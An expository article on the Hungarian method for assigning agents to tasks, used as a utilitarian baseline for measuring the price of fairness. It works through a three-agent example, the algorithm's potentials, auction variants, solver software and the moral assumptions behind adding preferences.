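# The Hungarian algorithm as a utilitarian baseline for assigning agents to tasks

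## The problem of matching agents to tasks

The Hungarian algorithm, or Hungarian method, is an exact procedure for pairing agents with tasks, one task to each agent, so that the total score of the pairs is as high as possible. Harold Kuhn presented it in 1955 in *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem*, using the example of an employer who has a numerical score for each of n persons in each of n jobs and wants the placement with the highest total score.

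The agents can be vehicles or robots as well as people. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (Lujak, Giordani et al., 2020) surveys fleets in which taxis, ambulances or meal couriers are the agents and their customers are the tasks. *Alternating Target-Path Planning for Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses the algorithm to assign targets to moving agents based on shortest-path distances. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model breaks a mission into subtasks, and an optimiser then gives each ground robot at most one subtask to keep the total time low.

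The total is only one way to judge an assignment. It can be high even when one agent does very badly, as long as the others do well enough to make up the difference. Researchers on multi-agent systems (groups of robots, vehicles or programs that act in a shared setting) have proposed many rules that are better for the agents who do badly. To measure how much such a rule lowers the total, they need a baseline. The assignment with the highest total is an obvious choice, and *DISPATCH* (Liu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) uses it as one of its baselines for robot teams.

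### Assignments and totals

Suppose n agents are matched one-to-one with n tasks. The preference matrix has a row for each agent and a column for each task, and the entry p_ij measures how well agent i and task j suit each other, with higher numbers for better matches. The number may represent how much the agent wants the task or how well the agent would perform it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the numbers have a different moral meaning.

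An assignment is a one-to-one pairing of the n agents with the n tasks. Its total preference is the sum of p_ij over its n pairs. If x_ij is 1 when agent i takes task j and 0 otherwise, this total is the sum of p_ij · x_ij over the whole table, and the one-to-one condition means that the x_ij add up to 1 in every row and every column. The utilitarian rule is to choose an assignment with the highest total preference, though several may tie. The rule is named after utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare.

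Mathematicians call finding such an assignment the linear sum assignment problem. *Linear Assignment Problems and Extensions*, by Burkard and Çela, divides any problem of this family into the assignment itself and an objective function that defines "the best way" to make it. The sum is one of several possible objectives, and someone who rejects it can replace it without changing the rest of the problem.

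A small example will serve throughout. Agents A, B and C face tasks 1, 2 and 3, with this preference matrix:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Three agents allow six assignments. Here A1 means that agent A takes task 1, and so on.

| Assignment | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B2 C3 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
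| A1 B3 C2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 19 |
| A3 B2 C1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| A3 B1 C2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A2 B3 C1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| A2 B1 C3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

The utilitarian rule selects A1 B2 C3. A and B each get the task that suits them best, while C gets the task that suits it worst, worth 1. If B and C trade tasks, C rises to 5, its highest value in any assignment, but B falls from 9 to 4. The total drops from 20 to 19, so the rule rejects the trade. A3 B1 C2 gives everyone 5, for a total of 15.

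Real problems seldom have this form, and Lujak and colleagues describe the usual ways to adapt them. If the numbers are costs, such as minutes of driving, the aim is the lowest total. Subtracting each preference p_ij from a constant W larger than all of them turns preferences into costs. Every assignment contains n pairs, so its total cost is nW minus its total preference, and the assignment with the lowest total cost has the highest total preference. With W = 11, for instance, A1 B2 C3 costs 1 + 2 + 10 = 13, which is 33 − 20. If there are more agents than tasks, one adds dummy tasks worth zero to every agent, and an agent assigned a dummy task stays idle. If an agent cannot do a task, giving that pair a very large cost rules it out.

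### Three meanings of "linear"

The robotics literature describes this baseline as having "linear preferences", meaning that the value of an assignment is the sum of its p_ij, with no curve or weight applied. A rise from 1 to 2 for C counts as much as a rise from 9 to 10 for B. This choice can change which assignment ranks higher. If we added the square roots of the values instead, so that each further point counted for less than the one before, A1 B2 C3 would score about 7.16 and A1 B3 C2 about 7.40, reversing their order.

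Economists use "linear" differently when they write about markets. In a Fisher market, buyers with budgets can divide items among themselves. *Price Competition in Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) defines such a market as linear if a buyer's utility is the sum of each item's value times the fraction of it that the buyer receives, so half an item is worth half as much as the whole. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025) treats this as arguably the simplest utility function a buyer could have. The formula looks much like the total preference of an assignment, but it describes how one buyer's utility grows with quantity, which is a separate matter from whether to add different buyers' utilities together. This proportionality also has no role when every agent takes one whole task, because no task is divided.

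A linear order, by contrast, ranks objects from best to worst without measuring the distances between them. In *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025), each agent's preference is a linear order on the objects. *Minimally rational reallocation of objects* (2026) also uses strict rankings, and its allocations are one-to-one pairings like the assignments here. *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes the cardinal model, in which agents supply numbers, from the ordinal model, in which they supply only an order, without the intensity of their preferences. Some problems allow either kind of input. In *Fair Societies*, Hosseini, Roy and Sethia (2025) study house allocation, where each agent must receive exactly one house, and let the agents' preferences be utilities or rankings.

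The utilitarian rule needs more than rankings. B and C both rank task 2 first, task 1 second and task 3 third. If task 1 has already gone to A, the rankings give no reason to assign task 2 to B rather than C. The choice depends on a one-point difference in the numbers (20 against 19). The rule therefore depends on information that rankings leave out, and its answer is only as good as that information.

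### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a reference result used to interpret other results. A total of 15 under a fair rule is hard to interpret by itself, but if the highest possible total is 20, the rule fell a quarter short of it.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis built their analysis in *The Price of Fairness* on this comparison. They define the price of fairness as the relative loss of efficiency under a fair allocation, (T* − T) / T*, where T* is the highest possible sum of the players' utilities and T is the sum under the fairer rule. In the running example, the price of fairness is 1/20, or 5 percent, for A1 B3 C2 and 5/20, or 25 percent, for giving everyone 5.

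*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the same measure but reports the share of the maximum total achieved rather than the share lost. In a bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose payoffs it must learn. Here, each choice applies to the whole group, and each agent receives its own payoff from the chosen arm. In one example with three agents and two arms, two agents get 1 from the left arm and 0 from the right, while the third gets 0 from the left and 1 from the right. Always choosing the left arm yields a total of 2, which is the maximum. Splitting the choice evenly gives each agent 0.5 on average, for a total of 1.5 and a utilitarian score of 75 percent.

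The baseline must be the true maximum, although a total close to it is good enough for practical uses such as a taxi firm's plan. Suppose a researcher stopped searching at A1 B3 C2 and took its total of 19 to be the best in the running example. The equal assignment would then seem to lose 4/19 of the best total, about 21 percent, when it really loses 25 percent, and a rule that selected A1 B3 C2 would seem to lose nothing. Any error in the baseline distorts the measured loss for every rule.

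### Why the problem needs an algorithm

With three agents, one can write out all the assignments and pick the best. The first agent can take any of n tasks, the next any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, so there are n! (n factorial) possible assignments. That is 3,628,800 for ten agents and 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 for twenty. A computer that checked a billion assignments every second would need about 77 years to check all the assignments for twenty agents.

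Schrijver, in *On the history of combinatorial optimization*, quotes the psychologist Thorndike, who in 1949 described taking the problem of placing personnel in jobs to a mathematician. The mathematician replied that there was no problem, because the number of permutations was finite and one had only to try them all. Thorndike called this "rather cold comfort", since ten men and ten jobs already meant more than three and a half million permutations. He proposed three rules of thumb instead, including one called the Method of Divine Intuition. Easterfield had already published an algorithm in 1946, which came out of research on posting Royal Air Force men from disbanded units. Its running time grows as 2ⁿn², which is about 420 million for n = 20. This is far less than 20!, but each added agent still more than doubles the work.

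A greedy procedure, which repeatedly makes the pair with the highest number in the table and crosses out its row and column, can miss the highest total even with two agents. Suppose their rows are (10, 9) and (9, 1). The greedy procedure gives the first agent the task worth 10 and leaves the second with the task worth 1, for a total of 11. The opposite pairing gives 9 + 9 = 18. Compared with this, the greedy pairing gives the first agent one more point and the second eight fewer. The opposite pairing is also more equal, so fairness can't justify the greedy procedure's lower total.

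*Truthful Mechanisms for Matching and Clustering in an Ordinal World* (2016) notes that the greedy procedure always achieves at least half of the best total. For tables without negative numbers, this is because each greedy pair uses up one agent and one task, and so blocks at most two pairs of the best assignment. Neither of those can be worth more than the greedy pair, or the procedure would have taken it first. The greedy total can fall close to this bound. With rows (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 0), for example, it is 10 and the best total is 19.8. A greedy total of 10 would be useless as a baseline, because if a fairer rule found the pairing worth 19.8, fairness would appear to increase the total.

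The optimal assignment is easy to find when every p_ij is the product of a nonnegative number for the agent and a nonnegative number for the task, such as the agent's speed and the task's size. By a classical inequality that Burkard and Çela cite, it pairs the largest agent number with the largest task number, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Preference matrices in general do not have this structure. In the running example, A is best at task 1 and B is best at task 2, so no single ranking of the agents fits both tasks.

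The greedy procedure finds the best assignment in the running example. It assigns A to task 1 for 10, then B to task 2 for 9, which leaves C with task 3 and gives a total of 20. But the same steps failed in the two-agent example, so following them doesn't show that 20 is the highest possible total. Listing all six assignments does show this, but with twenty agents the list would be too long to write out. Kuhn's method doesn't need the list because, along with the assignment, it produces a set of numbers that can be used to prove that no other assignment has a higher total.

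## How the Hungarian method finds the highest total

The numbers used to prove that an assignment has the highest total come from linear programming, the branch of mathematics for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities.

### The problem as a linear program

Finding the highest total is almost a linear program already. The variables are the x_ij, the sum to maximise is that of p_ij · x_ij, and the x_ij must add up to 1 in every row and every column. The only obstacle is that each x_ij must be 0 or 1. *A tale of three eras* (Kuhn, 2012) credits Votaw and Orden with first observing that the assignment problem is a linear program despite this requirement. We can replace it with the weaker requirement that no x_ij be negative, which lets agents split their time. In the running example, B and C might each spend half their time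 on task 2 and half on task 3, while A stays on task 1.

Allowing fractions doesn't change the best total. It can't lower the total, because every whole assignment remains available. By a theorem usually credited to Garrett Birkhoff's 1946 paper, every table of nonnegative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of whole assignments. (Kuhn finds the theorem implicit in earlier work by the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig.) The split just described is half of A1 B2 C3 and half of A1 B3 C2, so its total is 19.5, the average of their totals, 20 and 19. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so no table of fractions has a higher total than the best whole assignment.

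Birkhoff's theorem can be proved with the marriage theorem, a classical result in graph theory, which states that all the agents can have different tasks whenever every group of agents has at least as many possible tasks as members. Any k agents have k units of time to spend between them, and no task takes up more than one unit, so their time must fall on at least k different tasks. There is therefore an assignment that uses only pairs with x_ij above zero. Let t be the smallest x_ij among its pairs. Subtracting t from each of them lowers every row and column sum by t and makes at least one more entry zero. The rows and columns still have equal sums, so the argument applies again to what remains, and after at most n² rounds nothing is left. The amounts t are the weights of the average.

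### Potentials and the proof of optimality

Every linear program has a companion program, its dual, that bounds its value. Here the dual bounds the total score from above, using a number u_i for each agent and a number v_j for each task, called potentials. The potentials are valid if u_i + v_j is at least p_ij for every pair, and the dual minimizes the sum of all 2n potentials. In 1955, Kuhn described them as a budget that allots an amount to each person and each job, and called the budget adequate if the two allotments always cover the person's score in the job. He required the amounts to be nonnegative, but this makes no real difference, because adding a constant to every u_i and subtracting it from every v_j leaves each u_i + v_j unchanged.

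The sum of any valid potentials is at least as large as the total preference of every assignment. To see why, we can add up the inequality u_i + v_j ≥ p_ij over the n pairs in an assignment. Each agent and each task occurs exactly once, so the left side is the sum of all the potentials, and the right side is the assignment's total preference.

The slack of a pair is u_i + v_j − p_ij, the amount by which the sum of its potentials exceeds its preference. A pair with zero slack is called tight. An assignment's total falls short of the ceiling by exactly the sum of its pairs' slacks. If every pair is tight, the total reaches the ceiling, so no other assignment can have a higher total and no other valid potentials can have a smaller sum.

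Someone who distrusts the software can therefore easily check a baseline without knowing how the software found the assignment or the potentials. For twenty agents, they compare the 400 sums u_i + v_j with the preferences, add up the 40 potentials, and see whether the result equals the total of the proposed assignment.

### The steps of the method

The Hungarian method keeps a set of valid potentials and a partial assignment made only of tight pairs. In each round, it changes the potentials if necessary and assigns a task to one more agent.

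1. **Start.** Set each u_i to the highest number in row i and each v_j to 0. Every agent now has at least one tight pair. Go through the agents in order and give each one a task from its tight pairs if such a task is still free.
2. **Search.** Choose an agent without a task and make it the root of a search tree. Add every task that forms a tight pair with an agent in the tree. If another agent holds that task, add the holder as well, and continue from there.
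3. **Change the potentials.** If the tree can't grow and contains no free task, find the smallest slack, δ, between an agent in the tree and a task outside it. Lower u_i by δ for every agent in the tree and raise v_j by δ for every task in the tree. At least one new pair becomes tight, so return to step 2.
4. **Augment.** Once the tree reaches a free task, trace the path back from it to the root. Pairs outside the partial assignment alternate along this path with pairs inside it. Exchange them, so that each agent on the path gives up its present task, if it has one, for the next task along. The root now has a task and nobody has lost theirs without getting another. If any agent is still without a task, return to step 2.

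Kuhn's own starting rule also uses the highest number in each column. It begins from either the row maxima or the column maxima, whichever have the smaller sum. In the running example, both sets add up to 24.

To see that step 3 keeps the potentials valid, consider what happens to the slack of a pair:

| | Task in the tree | Task outside the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in the tree | no change | falls by δ |
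| Agent outside the tree | rises by δ | no change |

Slack falls only between an agent in the tree and a task outside it. Since δ was the smallest such slack, none becomes negative. The pairs in the partial assignment also stay tight. When a task joins the tree, the agent assigned to it joins too, and every agent except the root joins only in this way. Each assigned pair is therefore either entirely inside the tree or entirely outside it, and in both cases its slack doesn't change.

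The tree has one more agent than it has tasks, because every task in it has a holder and the root agent holds none. Each change of potentials therefore lowers their sum by δ, which is positive because otherwise the tree could still have grown. Each change also adds at least one new task to the tree. At most n − 1 tasks have holders, so the tree reaches a free task after at most n changes. The method needs at most n such searches, and it stops with every agent assigned and every assigned pair tight.

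Kuhn's 1955 proof assumed whole numbers and lowered the potentials one unit at a time, so their sum eventually had to stop falling. The growing-tree argument works for any real numbers. Running the method on the logarithms of positive preferences maximises the product of those preferences.

### The running example worked through

The highest numbers in the three rows are 10, 9 and 5, so the method starts with u = (10, 9, 5) and v = (0, 0, 0). The tight pairs are A1, B2 and C2. A takes task 1 and B takes task 2, which leaves C without a task.

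The search starts from C. C's only tight pair is with task 2, which B holds, so the tree contains C, B and task 2. The four pairs leading out of the tree are C1, with slack 5 − 2 = 3, C3, with 5 − 1 = 4, B1, with 9 − 5 = 4, and B3, with 9 − 4 = 5. Lowering u_B and u_C by the smallest slack, 3, and raising v_2 by 3 makes C1 tight, which adds task 1 and its holder A to the tree.

The search has not yet reached task 3. Its slack is 5 with A, 2 with B and 1 with C, so all three agents' potentials fall by the smallest slack, 1, and those of tasks 1 and 2 rise by 1. C3 becomes tight, and because task 3 is free, C takes it.

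| Stage | u for A, B, C | v for tasks 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Tight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 9, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 24 | A1, B2, C2 |
| After the change by 3 | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 21 | A1, B2, C1, C2 |
| After the change by 1 | 9, 5, 1 | 1, 4, 0 | 20 | A1, B2, C1, C2, C3 |

The assignment A1 B2 C3 has a total of 10 + 9 + 1 = 20, and the potentials also add up to 9 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 20. Because the two sums are equal, 20 is the highest possible total, which the greedy procedure had not established.

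Any assignment's total falls short of the maximum by the sum of its pairs' final slacks. In A1 B3 C2, only B3 isn't tight. Its slack is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1, so the total is 20 − 1 = 19. In A3 B1 C2, which gives everyone 5, A3 has slack 4 and B1 has slack 1, so the total is 20 − 5 = 15.

In this run C took the last free task, and nobody had to move. The two-agent table on which the greedy procedure failed, with rows (10, 9) and (9, 1), requires an exchange. The potentials start at u = (10, 9) and v = (0, 0). Both agents' tight pairs lead to task 1, and the first agent takes it, as in the greedy procedure. The second agent is now the root of a tree that contains both agents and task 1. The slack of task 2 is 1 with the first agent and 8 with the second, so the potentials change by 1, to u = (9, 8) and v = (1, 0). The path runs from the second agent to task 1, then to the first agent and then to task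 2. Exchanging the pairs along it undoes the early choice of the pair worth 10. The first agent moves to task 2 and the second takes task 1, for a total of 18, which equals the sum of the potentials.

### The version with crossed-out zeros

Textbooks often teach the method as a procedure on a table, in which one subtracts numbers from rows and columns and covers zeros with lines. This is the same method applied to the slacks. In the running example, subtracting each number from the highest number in its row gives the starting slacks, with rows (0, 4, 5), (4, 0, 5) and (3, 0, 4). The zeros mark the tight pairs.

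The next step is to choose as many zeros as possible with no two in the same row or column. Kőnig proved that this number equals the smallest number of lines through rows or columns needed to cover all the zeros. Here lines through row A and column 2 are enough, so at most two agents can have tight pairs at once. The method then subtracts the smallest uncovered number, 3, from every uncovered entry and adds it to any entry where two lines cross. The rows become (0, 7, 5), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1). Lines through columns 1 and 2 now cover all the zeros, and subtracting the smallest uncovered number, 1, from the uncovered entries gives (0, 7, 4), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). These are the slacks at the end of the worked run, and they include three zeros in different rows and columns, at A1, B2 and C3.

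This version can lower the upper bound, which is the sum of the potentials, faster because it adjusts all uncovered rows at once instead of searching from one agent at a time. Each step reduces the sum by the smallest uncovered number times the difference between n and the number of lines. In the four-by-four example in Kuhn's 2012 account, the sum is 28 after the preparation. It falls by 2 when two lines cover the zeros, then by 1 when three lines do, reaching the best total of 25.

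Many textbooks also subtract the smallest number in each column before drawing any lines. In the running example, this solves the problem at once. The starting slacks in the third column are 5, 5 and 4, and subtracting 4 puts a zero at C3. The corresponding potentials are u = (10, 9, 5) and v = (0, 0, −4), which also sum to 20. Valid potentials with the lowest sum are therefore not always unique, which matters when reading them as prices. With these potentials, the five points lost by giving everyone 5 are split into 1 for A3 and 4 for B1, the reverse of the earlier split, so only the sum of the slacks measures a real loss.

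### From Jacobi to Kuhn

Kőnig's theorem on lines and zeros covers tables in which each pair is either suitable or not. Jenő Egerváry extended it to tables of numbers in a 1931 paper published in Hungarian. Kuhn came across Kőnig's theorem in the summer of 1953 while reading Kőnig's book on graph theory, and a footnote led him to Egerváry's paper. He borrowed a Hungarian grammar and a large dictionary, and spent two weeks learning enough of the language to translate it. Egerváry's argument contained a way to reduce the general problem to a finite series of suitable-or-not problems, which Kőnig's method could solve, although Egerváry had not been looking for an algorithm. Kuhn named the combination the Hungarian method after Kőnig and Egerváry.

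That autumn Kuhn solved several twelve-by-twelve problems with three-digit entries by hand, in under two hours each. In a 1956 note that Kuhn quotes, Ford and Fulkerson report that a twenty-by-twenty problem took well over an hour with the simplex method, the general procedure for linear programs, and about thirty minutes of hand computation with the Hungarian method. In 1957 James Munkres proved that the number of operations in the Hungarian method grows no faster than a fixed power of n, which is why some authors call it the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm.

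In early 2006, François Ollivier, who studies differential equations, wrote to Kuhn about a much older solution in two Latin papers by Carl Gustav Jacobi, who had died in 1851. Jacobi wanted a bound for a system of differential equations, and computing it meant finding the highest total in a table. His procedure adds constants to some of the rows until a highest entry can be picked from each column with no two in the same row. Adding a constant to a row raises the total of every assignment equally, so the best assignment stays the best. Kuhn solved his four-by-four example both ways. Jacobi's method adds 0, 2, 3 and 5 to the rows, and the Hungarian method ends with row potentials of 0, −2, −3 and −5. Kuhn concluded that the two algorithms are the same, expressed in different terms.

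### Running times and current software

The steps above involve up to n searches, each with up to n changes of potentials. Searching the whole table for the smallest slack takes about n² operations per change, so the running time grows as n⁴. Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp, and independently Tomizawa, reduced this to n³ by recording, for each task outside the tree, its smallest slack with any agent inside. When an agent joins the tree, a single pass along its row updates the record, and a change of potentials lowers every recorded slack by the same δ, so each change takes only about n operations. For a thousand agents, at a billion operations a second, n⁴ operations take about 17 minutes and n³ operations take one second.

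Bertsekas (1981) gives the n³ bound for full tables of whole numbers and observes that no simplex-type method matched it. The work can be much smaller if many pairs are impossible. Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give a bound of n(m + n log n) for the Hungarian method, where m is the number of possible pairs. This was then the best known bound that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

The search for a free task is also a shortest-path problem. A move from an agent to a task has a length equal to the pair's slack, and a move from a task to its holder has length zero. The total change of potentials in one search equals the length of the shortest path from the root to a free task. In the running example, the shortest path from C to task 3 at the start has length 4, the sum of the changes by 3 and 1. A solver can therefore find the path with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest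 paths, and update the potentials once at the end of the search.

The *linear_sum_assignment* routine in SciPy, a widely used Python library, works this way. SciPy's manual describes it as a modified Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, which is a shortest-path method. A researcher who reports using "the Hungarian algorithm" may well have used a routine like this one. The baseline is the same either way, because any exact method returns the same highest total.

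Google's optimisation library OR-Tools contains two solvers. Google's *C++ Reference* describes one as an n⁴ version of the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm and recommends the other because it usually needs far fewer operations. The recommended solver adjusts prices instead of searching for shortest paths, and is more closely related to the auction algorithm, described at the end of this section.

### Costs, idle agents, forbidden pairs and ties

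Most software takes a table of costs and minimises the total. For costs c_ij the inequalities reverse, so u_i + v_j must be at most c_ij, and the sum of the potentials is a lower bound on the total cost, which the method raises as far as it can. SciPy minimises unless the user sets an option to maximise. Someone who enters the preferences of the running example and forgets the option will get an assignment with a total of 12, the lowest of the six. The program will give no warning, because this is a correct solution to the minimisation problem.

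When the numbers of agents and tasks differ, SciPy accepts the rectangular table directly and leaves the surplus agents or tasks unmatched. *Linear assignment problem*, from the documentation of the Python library Optax, states that the solution for a table with n rows and m columns contains as many pairs as the smaller of n and m. Adding the dummy tasks described earlier gives the same result. They can have any value, as long as it is the same for every dummy task and every agent, because the same number of agents stay idle in every assignment. If the running example had no task 3, the best assignment would be A1 B2 with a total of 19, and C would be idle.

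A very large cost keeps a forbidden pair out of the solution only if some assignment avoids all the forbidden pairs. If none does, the solver returns an assignment that includes one of them. It is safer to leave forbidden pairs out of the problem altogether, as Google's *Linear Sum Assignment Solver*, a guide to OR-Tools, does in an example with four workers and four tasks. The lowest cost is 265 when every pair is possible, and rises to 276 when worker 0 can't do task 3. When workers 0, 1 and 2 can each do only tasks 0 and 1, the program reports that no assignment is possible. The Hungarian method detects this when its search tree contains three agents and two tasks, with no possible pair leading out of it and so no δ to compute. Since version 1.4.0, SciPy has also accepted infinite costs, which can mark forbidden pairs.

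Ties matter more for research on fairness than for most other uses. Suppose C valued task 2 at 6 instead of 5. A1 B2 C3 and A1 B3 C2 would then both total 20, but the worst-off agent would get 1 in the first and 4 in the second. An exact solver may return either. If a study compares the worst-off agent's value under the utilitarian rule and under a fairer rule, changing the software or even reordering the rows could therefore change the result.

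Once the potentials sum to the highest total, an assignment achieves that total exactly when all its pairs are tight, meaning they have zero slack. One can therefore search among the assignments made entirely of tight pairs for the fairest, or report the range. In the original running example, A's only tight pair is A1 and B's is B2, which leaves task 3 for C, so the optimal assignment is unique.

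### The auction algorithm

In 1979, Dimitri Bertsekas proposed a different exact method, an auction in which agents bid for tasks. Every task has a price, which starts at zero. An agent without a task bids for the task j with the highest difference between p_ij and its price. The agent raises that price by the gap between its highest and second-highest differences, plus a small fixed amount ε. It then takes the task from any previous holder, who must bid again. The auction ends when every agent holds a task.

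The run below uses the running example with ε = 0.25 and lets C bid first.

| Bidder | Best difference | Second best | New price | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 on task 2 | 2 on task 1 | task 2: 3.25 | C holds task 2 |
| B | 5.75 on task 2 | 5 on task 1 | task 2: 4.25 | B takes task 2 from C |
| C | 2 on task 1 | 1 on task 3 | task 1: 1.25 | C holds task 1 |
| A | 8.75 on task 1 | 5 on task 3 | task 1: 5.25 | A takes task 1 from C |
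| C | 1 on task 3 | 0.75 on task 2 | task 3: 0.50 | C holds task 3 |

The result is A1 B2 C3 again. To prove it optimal, we can use the final prices as the potentials v_j and each agent i's best difference at those prices as u_i. These potentials are valid by construction. The best differences are 4.75 for A, 4.75 for B and 0.75 for C. Added to the prices, they come to 20.25, so no assignment can have a higher total. Since all the preferences are whole numbers, no total can exceed 20.

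The same argument gives the general guarantee. When an agent wins a task, its bid raises the price to a level that leaves the task at most ε worse for it than the best alternative. Other prices can only rise afterwards, so the alternatives cannot become more attractive. Each assigned pair therefore has a slack of at most ε at the end, and the total is within nε of the maximum. If the preferences are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n, the assignment is exactly optimal, because whole-number totals that differ by less than 1 must be equal.

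Without the small extra amount ε, an agent whose two best tasks were equally attractive would not raise the price, and agents could keep taking the same tasks from each other forever. But a small ε can make the auction slow. If three agents each value tasks 1 and 2 at 1,000 and task 3 at 0, they bid up the first two tasks in steps of about ε, and with ε = 0.25 they make thousands of bids before one of them takes task 3. The usual solution is to run the auction first with a large ε and then repeat it with smaller values, starting each time from the prices already reached.

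The recommended solver in Google's OR-Tools also reduces an ε in stages. Its source file, *linear_assignment.h*, describes it as a cost-scaling push-relabel algorithm taken from the work of Goldberg and Kennedy. Its running time is at most proportional to n · m · log(nC), where C is the largest cost. This can in principle be worse than the Hungarian method, but the developers write that they know of no class of problems where it is. To make the answer exact, the program multiplies all the costs by a factor larger than the total number of agents and tasks and continues until ε is 1 on this larger scale.

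The solver accepts only whole-number costs, so a researcher with decimal preferences must rescale and round them first. Rounding to the nearest multiple of r changes each preference by at most r/2 and the total for any assignment of n agents by at most nr/2. The returned assignment's true total is therefore at most nr below the maximum. With a hundred agents and preferences rounded to three decimals, the shortfall is at most 0.1.

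### Teams without a central computer

The Hungarian method as described so far needs the whole preference matrix in one place. Lujak and colleagues call this centralised coordination, and point out that it creates a single point of failure and that its information can go out of date during the computation. They distinguish it from distributed coordination, in which agents compute their bids in parallel and one fleet owner assigns the tasks, and from decentralised coordination, in which several owners share no common clock and agents act on local, possibly outdated information.

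The auction adapts well to both. A robot needs only its own row of preferences and the current prices, and a bid consists of a task, a price and the bidder's name. No robot has to reveal its whole row, although each bid reveals something about the gap between its two best options. With one auctioneer, the total is still guaranteed to be within nε of the maximum, or exactly the maximum if the preferences are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n. The auctioneer must be trustworthy, though. Lujak and colleagues warn that an owner who controls the shared values can manipulate them to influence what self-interested agents do.

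The auction can run without an auctioneer. Each robot keeps a list of the highest bid it knows for every task, and who made it, and passes this list to its neighbours. Whenever two lists differ, the higher bid replaces the lower one, and a fixed rule settles ties. If messages can travel between any two robots, directly or through others, every bid eventually reaches the whole team. A robot with old information may bid too little and lose a round, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee. Old prices are never higher than current ones, so they make the other tasks look better than they are. If a robot's task is within ε of the best alternative at old prices, it is also within ε at current prices. Without a centre, the auction takes longer because bids have to cross the network, and each robot has to send its neighbours messages that grow with the number of tasks.

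Robots can also divide the Hungarian method among themselves. Each robot keeps its own row and u_i, and all of them know the task potentials, the current holders and the search tree. Before each change of potentials, every robot in the tree reports its smallest slack with any task outside the tree, and the smallest report becomes δ. The answer is exact for any real numbers, and there is no ε to choose. But the robots must wait for every report, because a missing one could make δ too large and some potentials invalid. There can be up to n(n + 1)/2 rounds of reports, or 210 for twenty robots.

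A simpler scheme takes only n rounds. In each round, every robot without a task announces its highest preference among the remaining tasks, and the robot that announces the highest value is permanently assigned the task it prefers. This is the greedy procedure carried out through messages, so for nonnegative preferences it guarantees only half of the best total.

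## What the preference numbers must mean before they can be added

An exact solver finds the highest total in any table of numbers, even a table of random ones. That A1 B2 C3 has the highest total is a reason to choose it only if the numbers mean something suitable. The argument for the utilitarian rule has four premises:

1. Each p_ij measures a benefit to someone.
2. The numbers are comparable between agents, so a point in one row stands for as much benefit as a point in any other.
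3. Nothing matters in the choice of an assignment except these benefits.
4. A unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it.

Together, these premises imply that the assignment with the highest total is best. Premises 3 and 4 are moral claims, which people can reject even if they agree on every number in the table. Premises 1 and 2 are about the numbers, and if either is false, the total may not measure anything worth maximising.

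### Whose benefit the total adds up

The word "preference" suggests that p_ij records how much agent i likes task j, but many tables record something else. Kuhn's employer scored how well each person would do each job. A dispatcher who sends out ambulances cares about the patients, and a slightly slower crew may make a great difference to one patient and none to another. C's 1 for task 3 can therefore mean at least three things:

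| What p_ij measures | What C's 1 for task 3 means | Whose benefit the total adds up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's liking for the task | C would get little out of task 3 | The agents' |
| The agent's skill at the task | C would do task 3 badly | That of whoever gets the output |
| The benefit to the task's recipient | The person who needs task 3 would get little from C | The recipients' |

If B and C trade tasks, A1 B2 C3 becomes A1 B3 C2. If the numbers are likings, B loses five points and C gains four. If they are benefits to recipients, B and C neither gain nor lose. Instead, the benefit to the person who needs task 2 falls from 9 to 5, and the benefit to the person who needs task 3 rises from 1 to 4. The total drops by one point in both cases, but different people gain and lose, and by different amounts. Someone who objects to A1 B2 C3 because it treats C badly is assuming that the numbers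 are likings.

If the numbers measure skill, their total measures output. We can't treat that total as anyone's welfare until we know who gets the output. An employer who keeps all of it has a good reason to maximise it, but that reason is profit and doesn't depend on the four premises.

*Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) retells a story about four children who claim the same flute. One repaired it, one is the daughter of its previous owner, one can play it, and one has far fewer toys than the others. A table of skills favours the child who can play. A table of benefits to the children may favour the one with few toys. Neither table accounts for the claims of the child who repaired the flute or the previous owner's daughter, so anyone who takes those claims seriously must reject premise 3.

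Likings are also an imperfect measure of benefit. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argues that people who live with lasting deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems feasible, but that this doesn't make the deprivation go away. If C has done task 3 for years and now rates it 4 instead of 1, the total for A1 B2 C3 rises to 23 and the case for leaving C with task 3 looks stronger, although the task hasn't improved.

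### Shifting and stretching a row

Even if every number measures how much an agent likes a task, and each agent reports its own row, the agents may use different scales. The scales can differ in where zero lies and in how much liking one point represents.

Agents' preference numbers can have different zero points without affecting which assignment is best. Adding a constant to one agent's row, as Jacobi did, changes every total by the same amount, because each assignment contains exactly one pair from that row. Harsanyi (2008) likewise says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that adding utilities requires us to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are to begin with.

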